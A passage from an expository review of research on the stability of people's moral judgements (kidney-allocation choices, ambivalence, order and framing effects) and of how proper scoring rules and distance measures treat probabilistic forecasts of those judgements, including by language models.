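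Low model stability doesn't prove that someone's priorities changed. Boerstler and colleagues had made a similar comparison, using as a benchmark an artificial participant that applied a fixed rule without error. Models fitted to this participant's different sessions agreed on only 88% to 89% of pairs, because 60 choices are not enough to determine the rule exactly. Agreement was 80% to 81% for real participants and 73% to 75% for models of two different people. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between real participants and the benchmark as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. But someone with fixed priorities who decides close calls partly at random would also fall below the benchmark. An artificial participant with some randomness in its answers would have been a fairer comparison.

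Keswani and colleagues found lower response stability on comparisons that were difficult for the participant, among people who used many characteristics, and among those who took longer to answer. They conclude that instability is not just noise, since it depends on how people think about the choice. This doesn't rule out chance, because the Bradley–Terry model also predicts more random variation on close comparisons. The link with difficulty may also result partly from how difficulty is measured. Someone who answers erratically gets estimated weights near zero, which makes every comparison look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but Keswani and colleagues don't do so when they define difficulty.

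Splitting the participants at the median of each measure gave four groups.

| Response stability | Model stability | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 147 | Relied on few characteristics, and increasingly on the most important one |
| High | Low | 49 | Started with more characteristics, then narrowed them down |
| Low | High | 55 | Kept using many characteristics, with little change |
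| Low | Low | 153 | Used the most characteristics and changed their weights the most |

People in the last group also answered faster than those in the third, which may mean they deliberated less. The groups are relative, since a median split puts half of the participants in the low category however stable they all are. Dropout may also have affected the split, because Keswani and colleagues define overall model stability as a sum over consecutive sessions. Unless they adjusted for this, someone who did three sessions would score lower than an equally stable person who did five.

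### What instability did to prediction

Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of small neural network on each participant's own choices, holding back a fifth of the choices for testing. With one kind, the average error rate was 0.16 higher for people low on both measures of stability than for people high on both, and results for the other kind were similar. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early and small language model, on choices pooled from all the participants. This reduced the gap between the same two groups to 0.05, but the error rate was higher than the small networks' in every group. A model trained on everyone's choices misses much of what is particular to each person, including people who are easy to predict.

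A gap of 0.16 could arise even if the networks learned as much about the unstable people as about the stable ones. If one person gives their usual answer 96% of the time and another does so 80% of the time, a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would have error rates of 0.04 and 0.20, which is also a gap of 0.16. In the experiment, erratic answers probably also made the networks harder to train, but the error rate combines the two effects. Most of the comparisons appeared only once, so the researchers couldn't check whether a wrong prediction would have been right on another day.

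The result is also partly circular, because Keswani and colleagues formed the groups using the same choices that the networks had to predict. A person whose choices produce a different model in every session is bound to be hard to predict.

The change in error rates over time is more informative, because random variation around a fixed answer distribution would not make predictions steadily worse. Keswani and colleagues trained a network on a single session and measured its errors in later ones. For the group low on both measures, errors grew significantly after training on the first, third or fourth session, but not clearly after the second. The growth was small. For a network trained on the first session, their regression implies an increase of about four percentage points between the 10th and the 240th later comparison. The most stable group's errors also grew a little in most cases. So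 there was probably some real drift within two weeks, but much less than one might infer from the 0.16 gap.

### Limits of the designs

Almost all of this evidence comes from members of the public who judged invented cases and had nothing at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently, or less. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that people's judgements about real cases might be steadier than their survey answers. They doubt that expertise would solve the problem, because some of the irrelevant influences on other people's judgements also affect moral philosophers.

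As in panel surveys, dropout probably makes people look more stable than they are. Dropout was heavy in Keswani and colleagues' study, where fewer than a third of participants ended up in the analysis.

Remembering earlier answers would have the same effect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tried to prevent this by changing the characters' names between the first two sessions. The kidney studies mixed the repeated comparisons in with dozens of others, and shuffled the order of the characteristics and the left-right positions of the patients. But the shuffling might itself have changed some answers, so part of the measured instability may be sensitivity to screen layout.

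The hardest limit to overcome is that a series of choices doesn't show why someone changed their answer. Keswani and colleagues could therefore rarely tell a considered change from fatigue. They suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, but their data show that this may not be enough. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each characteristic had influenced them. These ratings matched the choices least well among people whose responses were highly stable, who relied on few characteristics but reported that many had mattered.

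## Experiments on ambivalence and on the context of the question

Counting how often someone's answers change doesn't show whether they have strong reasons on both sides or hardly any reasons at all. To find out, psychologists ask people about their favourable and unfavourable reactions separately. Other experimenters let people decline to choose, or alter the order and wording of the questions.

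### Measuring ambivalence

On an ordinary scale from "very wrong" to "perfectly fine", a torn person and an indifferent person may both mark the middle. In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan proposed splitting such scales in two. For the kind lie, a researcher would ask how good its good side is, ignoring anything bad, and then how bad its bad side is, ignoring anything good. If P is the positive rating and N the negative one, the most popular way to combine them is the Griffin index:

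ambivalence = (P + N) / 2 − |P − N|.

The first term is the average strength of the two reactions, and the second is a penalty for how unequal they are. On a scale from 1 to 4, someone who is torn (4 and 4) has an index of 4, and someone who is indifferent (1 and 1) has an index of 1. A one-sided person (4 and 1) has an index of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5.

The same formula can be written as (3 × weaker rating − stronger rating) / 2. A person who gives ratings of 4 and 2 therefore has an index of (6 − 4) / 2 = 1, the same as the indifferent person, despite having a strong reaction and a definite leaning. Researchers who want to distinguish these two people need to keep both ratings as well as the index.

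Researchers can measure ambivalence indirectly, through separate ratings, or directly, by asking people whether they feel torn. Cavazza, Pillaud and Butera (2019), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, call the first "potential" ambivalence and the second "felt" ambivalence. Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, studied how potential ambivalence leads to felt ambivalence, measuring people's reactions in one experiment and manipulating them in two more. People felt more ambivalent when they had more reactions that conflicted with their main view, but each extra reaction added less than the one before.

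People can also feel torn for reasons that the two ratings miss, for instance because someone they respect disagrees with them.

### Whether ambivalence predicts variable answers

In 1995 the political scientists Michael Alvarez and John Brehm tested whether conflicting values make answers about abortion harder to predict. They used the General Social Survey, which asks whether abortion should be legal in each of several circumstances, such as after a rape or when the family is too poor for another child. An ordinary probit model, a standard tool for yes-or-no answers, gives each person a leaning based on characteristics such as religion. It then adds a random error and predicts a yes if the total is above zero. The error normally has the same spread for everyone, but Alvarez and Brehm let it differ between people:

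probability of yes = Φ(leaning / spread).

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The logarithm of the spread is a weighted sum of factors that might make a person's answers more variable, including a conflict between their values. A larger spread moves the probability of a yes closer to 50%. With a leaning of 0.5, that probability is 69% when the spread is 1 and 60% when the spread is 2.

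Alvarez and Brehm found a larger spread of answers among people who valued both the life of the fetus and a woman's right to choose. But each person answered each question only once, so the spread describes how much similar people differ from one another. Ten people who each say yes on seven days out of ten would produce much the same data as seven people who always say yes and three who always say no.

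People may also be hard to predict because they know too little to be sure of their answer. Alvarez and Brehm (1997), in *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?*, concluded that this uncertainty, not ambivalence, explained why answers about racial policy varied. Zaller and Feldman's findings on aid to Black Americans pointed to ambivalence instead, but the two pairs may have measured different things. Zaller and Feldman coded what people said about the policy itself, while Alvarez and Brehm looked for conflicts between general beliefs such as individualism and authoritarianism.

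Asking the same people twice is a more direct test. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, 2020) analysed a panel of Florida voters who were asked in early 1999, and again about four months later, whether they were pro-choice, pro-life, neutral or unsure. Of the 418 who answered both times, 25% gave a different answer the second time, including 10% who switched between pro-choice and pro-life.

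In the first interview, the voters had also rated how far they agreed that they had mixed feelings about abortion and that their views on it were "absolutely correct". Those with mixed feelings were more likely to change their answer, but mainly if they were also certain of their views. Each extra point on the five-point scale of mixed feelings multiplied the odds of changing by about 1.5 among the most certain voters, but by only 1.07 among those with relatively low certainty, which was not statistically significant.

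Luttrell and colleagues suggest that people who are sure they are right may still change their answers because they trust whatever comes to mind. They give the same firm answer every time if all their thoughts support it, but if their thoughts conflict, their firm answer depends on which thought came up. In three earlier studies by the same researchers, students with mixed views who were more certain also changed their answers more. The Florida data showed a similar trend, but it was not significant.

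The effect of mixed feelings on stability depended on certainty, which may be why earlier studies, few of which considered certainty, disagreed about whether ambivalence makes attitudes less stable. Asking people how sure they are is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will repeat their answer, unless the researcher also asks about mixed feelings. Feeling torn also predicted change, but its effect did not depend on certainty.

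### When people may decline to choose

Most of the experiments described so far forced people to pick a side. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, and gave one group the extra option of flipping a coin.

| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
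|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who could flip a coin did so in 30% of their answers. People who had to choose gave the less popular patient 17% of the vote. Splitting the 275 coin flips equally between the patients, as if people had no preference in those cases, gives that patient 23%, and ignoring the flips gives 11%. To match the 17%, about 71% of the flips would have to go to the more popular patient. Many people who would rather flip a coin still seem to lean one way when a survey makes them choose.

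The difference can be much larger for some questions. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose which patient would get a kidney, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Someone who thinks the decision should be left to chance might still choose the lighter drinker in ten out of ten forced choices, and so appear perfectly stable.

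People may have different reasons for wanting to flip a coin. In a second experiment, 132 people answered 40 questions each with the coin available, and 106 of them used it at least once. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to each of these people's answers. In one model, people flip a coin when the two patients have nearly equal claims. In another, they do so when both claims are strong, and in a third when both are weak. Every model gives each of the three possible responses a score, and then

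probability of a response = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all three responses.

In the model based on nearly equal claims, the score for choosing patient A is the strength of A's claim minus the strength of B's, the score for choosing B is the negative of that difference, and the coin has a fixed score. If the difference and the coin's score are both 0.5, the person will choose A 42% of the time, B 16% of the time and the coin 42% of the time. Without the coin option, they will choose A 63% of the time if they settle the undecided cases at random, or 73% if they follow their leaning and split those cases between A and B in the same ratio as the decided ones.

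The nearly-equal model fit 29 of the 106 people best, and the model with two strong claims fit 22 best. A general-purpose neural network, which doesn't explain the indecision, did best for another 30. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that no single model suits everyone. That is plausible, but they fitted each model to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 20, so chance must have strongly affected which model came first.

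*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models hardly ever chose to flip a coin to decide who got a kidney, though newer models may behave differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped a coin most often, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

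When they had to choose, the models also rarely departed from their usual answer. Between 0.2% and 6% of their answers were for the patient they chose less often, compared with 17% of people's answers. The human figure includes stable disagreements between people, so it doesn't show that any one person is less consistent than a model. The coin flips are better evidence of a difference, because each one is an individual's decision not to choose.

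Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on another 10 answers from each person. The best model predicted 77% of the answers when people had to choose a patient, and 66% when they could flip a coin instead. The models learned to predict coin flips, but over 60% of those predictions were for questions where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed over 75% of the coin flips people actually made.

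This is roughly what we would expect if the models had learned how often people flip a coin but not when. If people flip a coin 30% of the time, a model that does so at random will be wrong in 70% of the cases where it flips one. The models saw descriptions of the two patients but nothing about who was answering, so they could do much better only if everyone was undecided about the same patients.

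### What people say while deciding

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about choices between kidney patients and encouraged them to explain their reasoning. Two of the three choices came from the experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many participants had changed their answers. Six interviewees expressed uncertainty about their judgements. Four changed their minds about whether a characteristic was relevant while discussing it. One of these four first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then gave them weight as a sign of quality of life.

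In one comparison, patient A had a dependant and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependants and would gain 20 years. One participant found this really difficult and chose B because of the extra years. Another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose A because A had waited longer. A third imagined that A's dependant was a child who would be a young adult in 10 years, and chose A, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

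Each patient's listed characteristics included the number of dependants but not their ages. If the third participant had imagined an elderly parent on another day, they would not have had this reason for choosing A. The researchers point out that people may answer inconsistently because they fill in missing information differently each time. Twenty people are too few to estimate how often this happens, and explaining a choice may itself change people's minds. Still, the interviews provide some information that recorded choices leave out.

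### Order, wording and framing

In a 2012 experiment, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman varied the order in which people read moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone can divert a runaway trolley, and in another, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. People are more likely to judge these two cases alike if they read about the push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects of about the same size among philosophers, other academics and non-academics. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

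They tested philosophers again in a 2015 study. Making them wait and consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effects of order. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

An order effect is not always a mistake. Reading about the push may make someone notice a reason against sacrificing people that also applies to diverting the trolley. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that we should distinguish this kind of updating from an effect of order alone. If the person has learned something from the earlier case, they should still make the new judgement a week later, when a researcher asks only about diverting the trolley.

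Framing experiments describe the same outcomes in different words. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known one in 1981, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average outcome, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 people die. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 2014 and found an effect about half as large, at 0.60 standard deviations compared with 1.13 originally.

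For moral judgements in general, the effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses seems to be smaller still. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants, Kelsey McDonald and colleagues found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations between groups. It fell to 0.22 when they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. On a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, an effect of 0.50 would change the share of people answering yes by about 20 percentage points, and 0.22 would change it by about 9.

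In a 2016 review, the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton used results like these to estimate how often framing changes moral judgements. She concluded that, on average, about 80% of judgements would have been the same under either framing.

However, most of these experiments show each person only one version of a question, so they measure only the net change. If approval falls from 60% to 40%, the new wording might have turned 20% of people against the action, or it might have turned 30% against it and 10% in favour. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore argued in a 2021 paper that researchers should show both versions to the same people. But some people would answer differently even if the wording stayed the same, as some did in the repeated kidney choices. Such a study therefore also needs to repeat one version unchanged.

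Later research has not supported some other supposed influences on moral judgement. In a 2008 experiment with 40 people, Simone Schnall and colleagues found that thinking about cleanliness made moral judgements less severe, by 0.60 standard deviations. When David Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 208 people in 2014, the difference was 0.01. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies of whether disgust makes people judge more harshly, and found a small effect of 0.11 standard deviations that disappeared after they corrected for publication bias. Incidental disgust, such as from a bad smell in the room, is therefore probably not a major reason why people's answers vary.

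Context may matter most when a person has little else to decide by. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), participants chose which of two equally large groups of hostages to save. Feedback taught some of them an arbitrary rule based on how the people were arranged in the pictures, and they kept following it after the feedback stopped. In a second experiment, when the rule conflicted with saving more lives, participants preferred to save more lives. Participants may have treated the task as a puzzle with correct answers, so the results are weak evidence that anyone adopted a new moral rule. But they suggest that arbitrary features of a task can settle a tie without overriding a consideration people care about.

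### Forecasts need a context

Suppose a person always says a kind lie is wrong after answering a question about honesty, but says so only 40% of the time after a question about kindness. If the two earlier questions are equally common, the person will say "wrong" 70% of the time overall. A forecaster who knows which question came first can predict "wrong" after the honesty question and "not wrong" after the kindness question, and will be right 80% of the time, compared with at most 70% for a forecaster who doesn't know.

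A forecast should therefore specify the wording, the available answers and any earlier questions that might matter. In the coin example, the same person chose patient A 42% of the time when the coin was an available answer and at least 63% of the time when it wasn't.

Achen blamed vague questions for inconsistent answers, and such questions also make forecasting harder. Good Authority's *The deep complexity of public opinion about abortion* (2026) criticises polls that ask only whether people are pro-life or pro-choice, because support for an abortion depends on the reason for it and on how late in the pregnancy it takes place.

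### Questions that separate people with the same answers

Imagine three people who each say "wrong" 70% of the time. One is torn, one is indifferent, and the third is the person whose answers depend on the previous question. If a researcher records only their answers, and not the order of the questions, then the same forecast will have the same expected score for all three, whichever scoring method the researcher uses. Telling them apart requires more information:

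| | Torn | Indifferent | Depends on the previous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings of the good and bad sides of the lie | Both high | Both low | Could be high or low |
| Share of "wrong" answers after the honesty question | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Share of "wrong" answers after the kindness question | 70% | 70% | 40% |

A single option to decline is less useful, because people who are torn and people who are indifferent might both choose it. Offering several versions, such as "there are strong reasons on both sides" and "it doesn't matter much either way", would be more informative.

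Philosophers also distinguish indifference from a hard choice by slightly improving one of the options. Someone who is indifferent should then prefer the improved option, while someone who is torn may stay torn. For the kind lie, a researcher could make the friend a little more sensitive to criticism. But the person has to consider the change important enough to count. Most of McElfresh and colleagues' participants still flipped a coin when the difference was one drink a week.

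The extra questions can affect the answers. Asking someone to rate the good and bad sides of a kind lie makes them think about both, and if people answer from whatever is on their mind, this could change their next answer. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking for the ratings after the moral question. They can also ask only some participants for the ratings and check whether the others answer differently.

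## How scoring rules and distances treat an uncertain answer

Suppose a forecaster knows that the person in the earlier example calls a kind lie wrong seven times out of ten. The forecaster can state a 70% chance of "wrong", or round up and claim to be certain. Both forecasts have the same accuracy, since both favour "wrong". Other scores distinguish them, but some score the rounded forecast better.

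### The Brier score and propriety

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that scoring systems could tempt weather forecasters to predict something other than what they expected. He proposed a score to remove the temptation. For each possible answer, we subtract the outcome (1 for the answer given, 0 for the rest) from the forecast probability and square the difference. The score is the sum of these squares, and it ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

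If the person says "wrong", the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If they say "not wrong", it scores 0.98. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. The forecaster who claims to be certain scores 0 on seven days in ten and 2 on the other three, which averages 0.60.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. To prove that the Brier score is strictly proper, take one possible answer, which the person gives with probability *q* and to which the forecast gives probability *p*. The expected squared difference for this answer is

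*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Adding this up over all the possible answers, whose true probabilities sum to 1, gives

expected Brier score = Σ(*p* − *q*)² + 1 − Σ*q*².

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when every *p* equals its *q* and positive otherwise. The remainder, 1 − Σ*q*², depends only on the person. In the kind lie example, it is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42, which is also the chance that the person's answers on two random days differ.

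Brier's example about rain has the same numbers. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would do best by giving rain a 30% chance every time, for a score of 0.42. Always saying 20% would score 0.44. The actual forecasts, which varied by occasion, scored 0.19. A forecaster can likewise score better than 0.42 on the kind lie by knowing more about the occasion. In the earlier example, the answer depends on whether a question about honesty or kindness came first. A forecaster who knows which came first, and gives "wrong" a 100% or 40% chance accordingly, has an expected Brier score of 0.24.

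### The log score

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the answer that occurred. With natural logarithms, the 70% forecast scores 0.36 when the person says "wrong" and 1.20 when they say "not wrong", which averages 0.61 if they say "wrong" 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives "wrong" a probability of 100% gets an infinitely bad score the first time the person says "not wrong".

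This score is strictly proper too. The expected log score of a forecast exceeds that of the true probabilities by Σ*q* ln(*q*/*p*), which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because −ln *x* is at least 1 − *x*, and equals it only when *x* = 1, we can put *x* = *p*/*q* and get

Σ*q* ln(*q*/*p*) ≥ Σ*q*(1 − *p*/*q*) = Σ(*q* − *p*) = 0,

so the excess is zero only when *p* = *q* for every answer.

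| Forecast for "wrong" | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | infinite |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 (breaking the tie at random) | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Nobody can beat 0.70 by misreporting, but every forecast above 50% does equally well.

Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that proper scoring rules share a common structure. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005 report; 2007 journal article) gives a rigorous version of the result. For a yes-or-no question, the best achievable expected score can be drawn as a curve over the true probability *q*. For the Brier score, the curve is 2*q*(1 − *q*), an arch that rises from 0 at each end to 0.5 in the middle. If we fix the forecast at 70% and let *q* vary, the expected score is the straight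 line 0.18*q* + 0.98(1 − *q*). This line touches the arch at *q* = 0.7 and lies above it everywhere else, so 70% is the best forecast only when the true probability is 70%. Any arch that is curved along its whole length gives a strictly proper rule in the same way. For the error rate, the curve is two straight lines that meet at a peak. The lines for a 70% forecast and a 90% forecast both run along the same side of the peak, so the error rate gives both forecasts the same expected score.

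The height of the arch measures how uncertain the answer is, and researchers can use it to decide what to ask. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, build a system that predicts a person's survey answers after asking a few questions. It can choose each question to reduce the expected uncertainty about the answers it has to predict. They point out that the choice of questions is consistent with the final evaluation if the measure of uncertainty comes from the scoring rule, such as 1 − Σ*q*² for the Brier score.

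Strictly proper rules all give the best expected score to the same forecast, but they can rank two flawed forecasts differently. Suppose a person answers "wrong" 70% of the time, and one model gives that answer a 90% chance while another gives it 45%. Lower scores are better under both rules used here. The overconfident model has the better expected Brier score (0.50 versus 0.55) but the worse expected log score (0.76 versus 0.74). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that more data doesn't settle such disagreements. Researchers therefore have to choose a rule according to which mistakes matter to them.

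Scores are also hard to compare across people or questions. A perfect forecaster would have an expected Brier score of 0.095 for someone who says "wrong" 95% of the time, compared with 0.42 for the person who says it 70% of the time. A model could therefore score much better on the steadier person even if its predicted probabilities were further from the true ones for that person.

### Near misses on an ordered scale

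Many moral questions are answered on a scale, such as "perfectly fine", "mostly fine", "mostly wrong" and "very wrong". Suppose a person answers "very wrong", and two models each gave that answer a probability of 30%. The first model put the other 70% on "mostly wrong", and the second put it on "perfectly fine". Both models have a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 1.20, although the first came much closer.

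In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed a score for ranked categories that gives credit for closeness. The usual modern form of this ranked probability score (RPS) takes the forecast's cumulative probability at each step of the scale, which is the probability of an answer at or below that step. It compares this with 1 if the actual answer was at or below the step and 0 if it was not, then adds up the squared differences. The first model's cumulative probabilities are 0, 0, 0.7 and 1, and those of the actual answer are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its RPS is 0.49. The second model's are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, so its RPS is 1.47.

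The RPS is strictly proper because each step is a yes-or-no question to which the Brier proof applies. If *P* and *Q* are the forecast and true cumulative probabilities,

expected RPS = Σ(*P* − *Q*)² + Σ*Q*(1 − *Q*).

When a model gives a single answer, the RPS equals the number of steps between that answer and the person's, so researchers can use it to compare a digital twin that gives only one answer with a model that gives probabilities.

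The RPS treats all steps as equally important, which may not suit a moral scale. Moving from "mostly fine" to "mostly wrong" reverses the judgement, whereas moving from "mostly wrong" to "very wrong" only strengthens it. Researchers can give the middle step more weight, and the score will still be proper because it is a weighted sum of proper scores. They should choose the weights before seeing the results, because different weights can change which model scores best.

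### How harsh a score should be

The log score depends only on the probability given to the answer that occurred. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that nothing else should count when we judge a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and point to the atmospheric scientists who prefer scores that are sensitive to distance. The sum of the log scores over a whole questionnaire also has a natural meaning. If a forecaster treats the answers as independent, it is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the complete set of answers. A forecaster who called one of those answers impossible gave the complete set a probability of zero, and on this view deserves an infinitely bad score.

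The objection is that one surprising answer can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel make this point about the continuous version of the log score, which penalises a forecast harshly for giving the outcome too little probability, however close the forecast was overall. In surveys, the surprise may be a slip. Participants in the kidney experiments departed from their usual choice about 1% of the time even on uncontroversial comparisons. For a person with a firm view who slips that often, three forecasts of the usual answer have these expected scores:

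| Forecast for the usual answer | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0230 | 0.081 |
| 99% | 0.0198 | 0.056 |
| 99.99% | 0.0200 | 0.092 |

Suppose a person with a stable attitude gives the wrong answer by mistake 1% of the time. It hardly matters to the expected Brier score whether the forecaster says 99% or 99.99%, but the expected log score is worse for 99.99% than for 95%. That is fair if the aim is to predict the next answer, slips included, because a forecast of 99.99% implies that slips are a hundred times rarer than they are. If the aim is to find the person's stable attitude, the log score penalises the forecaster for the person's carelessness.

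Infinite scores are also a practical problem when a researcher estimates a model's probabilities by sampling its replies. A model that says "not wrong" 10% of the time will never say it in 35% of batches of ten replies. The researcher would then record a probability of zero and could, purely by chance, give the model an infinitely bad score.

One common remedy is to score any probability below 1% as 1%. But if the other probabilities are left unchanged, the rule is no longer proper. For the person who slips 1% of the time, a forecaster who claimed complete certainty would get an expected log score of 0.046, better than the 0.056 for reporting the true probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, researchers can avoid this by adjusting both probabilities, so that they score a forecast of 100% as 99%.

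The forecasting website Metaculus uses the log score, while Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. For moral questions with unordered answers, the Brier score seems the safer default when people often answer by mistake or the probabilities come from a few samples. The log score is better for checking whether a model rules out answers that people sometimes give.

### Distances to a single answer

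Another approach is to measure the distance between the forecast and a probability distribution that puts 100% on the recorded answer. Several popular distances then favour forecasts that are too confident.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. When the target is one answer, it equals 1 minus the probability that the forecast gave to that answer. Its expected value for the kind lie is

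0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*,

which keeps falling as *p* rises to 1. The forecasts of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5 get 0.30, 0.42 and 0.50, so a forecaster who knows the truth does better by claiming to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same rule as the linear score and show that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

Total variation here is also the chance that a reply drawn at random from the forecast differs from the person's answer. Drawing replies from a model and counting how many match therefore has the same flaw, which is why a model that imitated the person perfectly matched only 58% of the answers in the first section.

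On an ordered scale, researchers often use the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. When the target is a single answer, all the probability has to move to that answer, so the total work is the average number of steps between the forecast and the answer.

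Suppose the person's probabilities on the four-point scale are 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, from "perfectly fine" to "very wrong". Each bit of forecast probability adds to the expected distance according to where it sits on the scale:

| Answer | Expected steps from the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Perfectly fine | 1.9 |
| Mostly fine | 1.1 |
| Mostly wrong | 0.7 |
| Very wrong | 1.1 |

A forecast's expected distance is the average of these figures, weighted by the forecast probabilities, so the forecaster minimizes it by putting all the probability on the answer with the lowest figure, "mostly wrong". This is the median answer, which always has the fewest expected steps. That forecast has an expected distance of 0.70, compared with 1.02 for a forecast that matches the true distribution.

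The Brier score and the RPS avoid the problem by giving credit for spread. With one recorded answer, they can be written as

Brier score = 2 × (chance that a reply drawn from the forecast differs from the answer) − (chance that two replies drawn from the forecast differ)

RPS = (average steps from a drawn reply to the answer) − ½ × (average steps between two drawn replies).

In the Brier score, the first term is twice the total variation distance, and in the RPS it is the earth mover's distance. The second term lowers the score of a forecast that spreads its probability, by just enough to give the true distribution the best expected score. In the example, the true distribution has an expected RPS of 1.02 − 0.51 = 0.51. A forecast that is certain of "mostly wrong" gets no reduction and stays at 0.70. A researcher who can only sample a model's replies can also use these formulas, because comparing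 separate replies with one another gives an unbiased estimate of the second term.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is less extreme than total variation, but it still favours overconfidence. It compares the forecast and the answer with a distribution halfway between them, and averages the two Kullback–Leibler divergences. Suppose the forecast gives "wrong" a probability of *p* and the person says "wrong". The halfway distribution gives "wrong" (1 + *p*)/2 and "not wrong" (1 − *p*)/2. The divergence from the answer to the halfway distribution is ln(2/(1 + *p*)), and the divergence from the forecast is *p* ln(2*p*/(1 + *p*)) + (1 − *p*) ln 2. Their average is

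J(*p*) = ln 2 + ½[*p* ln *p* − (1 + *p*) ln(1 + *p*)],

which changes with *p* at a rate of ½ ln(*p*/(1 + *p*)). If the person says "not wrong", the score is J(1 − *p*). The expected score, *q*J(*p*) + (1 − *q*)J(1 − *p*), is therefore lowest where

*q* ln(1 + 1/*p*) = (1 − *q*) ln(1 + 1/(1 − *p*)).

If *q* = 0.7 and the forecaster states the truth, the left side is 0.62 and the right side is 0.44, so the forecaster can improve the score by raising *p*. The two sides meet at about 0.56 when *p* is about 0.82, so a forecaster who wants the best expected score should say 82% when the truth is 70%. This lowers the expected divergence only slightly, from 0.185 to 0.179, but a model trained to minimise it would drift towards overconfidence. Some researchers use the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which distorts the forecast much more. The best forecast is then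 complete certainty, with an expected distance of 0.25 compared with 0.42 for the truth.

### Distances to repeated answers

These distances make more sense when the researcher has asked the person many times and can compare the forecast with the observed share of each answer. If the person says "wrong" in 700 of 1,000 independent answers, a 70% forecast of "wrong" has a total variation distance of 0, while a 100% forecast has a distance of 0.30. With only a few answers, chance can move the observed share away from 70%.

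With two answers, the share of "wrong" is 0 with probability 0.09, one half with probability 0.42, and 1 with probability 0.49. A perfect forecast of 0.7 then misses it by an average of

0.09 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.29.

The same calculation for other forecasts and numbers of answers gives these expected total variation distances:

| Number of answers | Forecast 1.0 | Forecast 0.7 | Forecast 0.5 |
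|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.420 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.290 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.112 | 0.212 |
| Unlimited | 0.300 | 0 | 0.200 |

With two answers from the person, the distance is nearly the same for the true forecast, a 50% forecast and a completely certain one, and the 50% forecast scores slightly better than the other two. With ten answers, the true forecast clearly scores best, but it still appears to be wrong by 11 percentage points.

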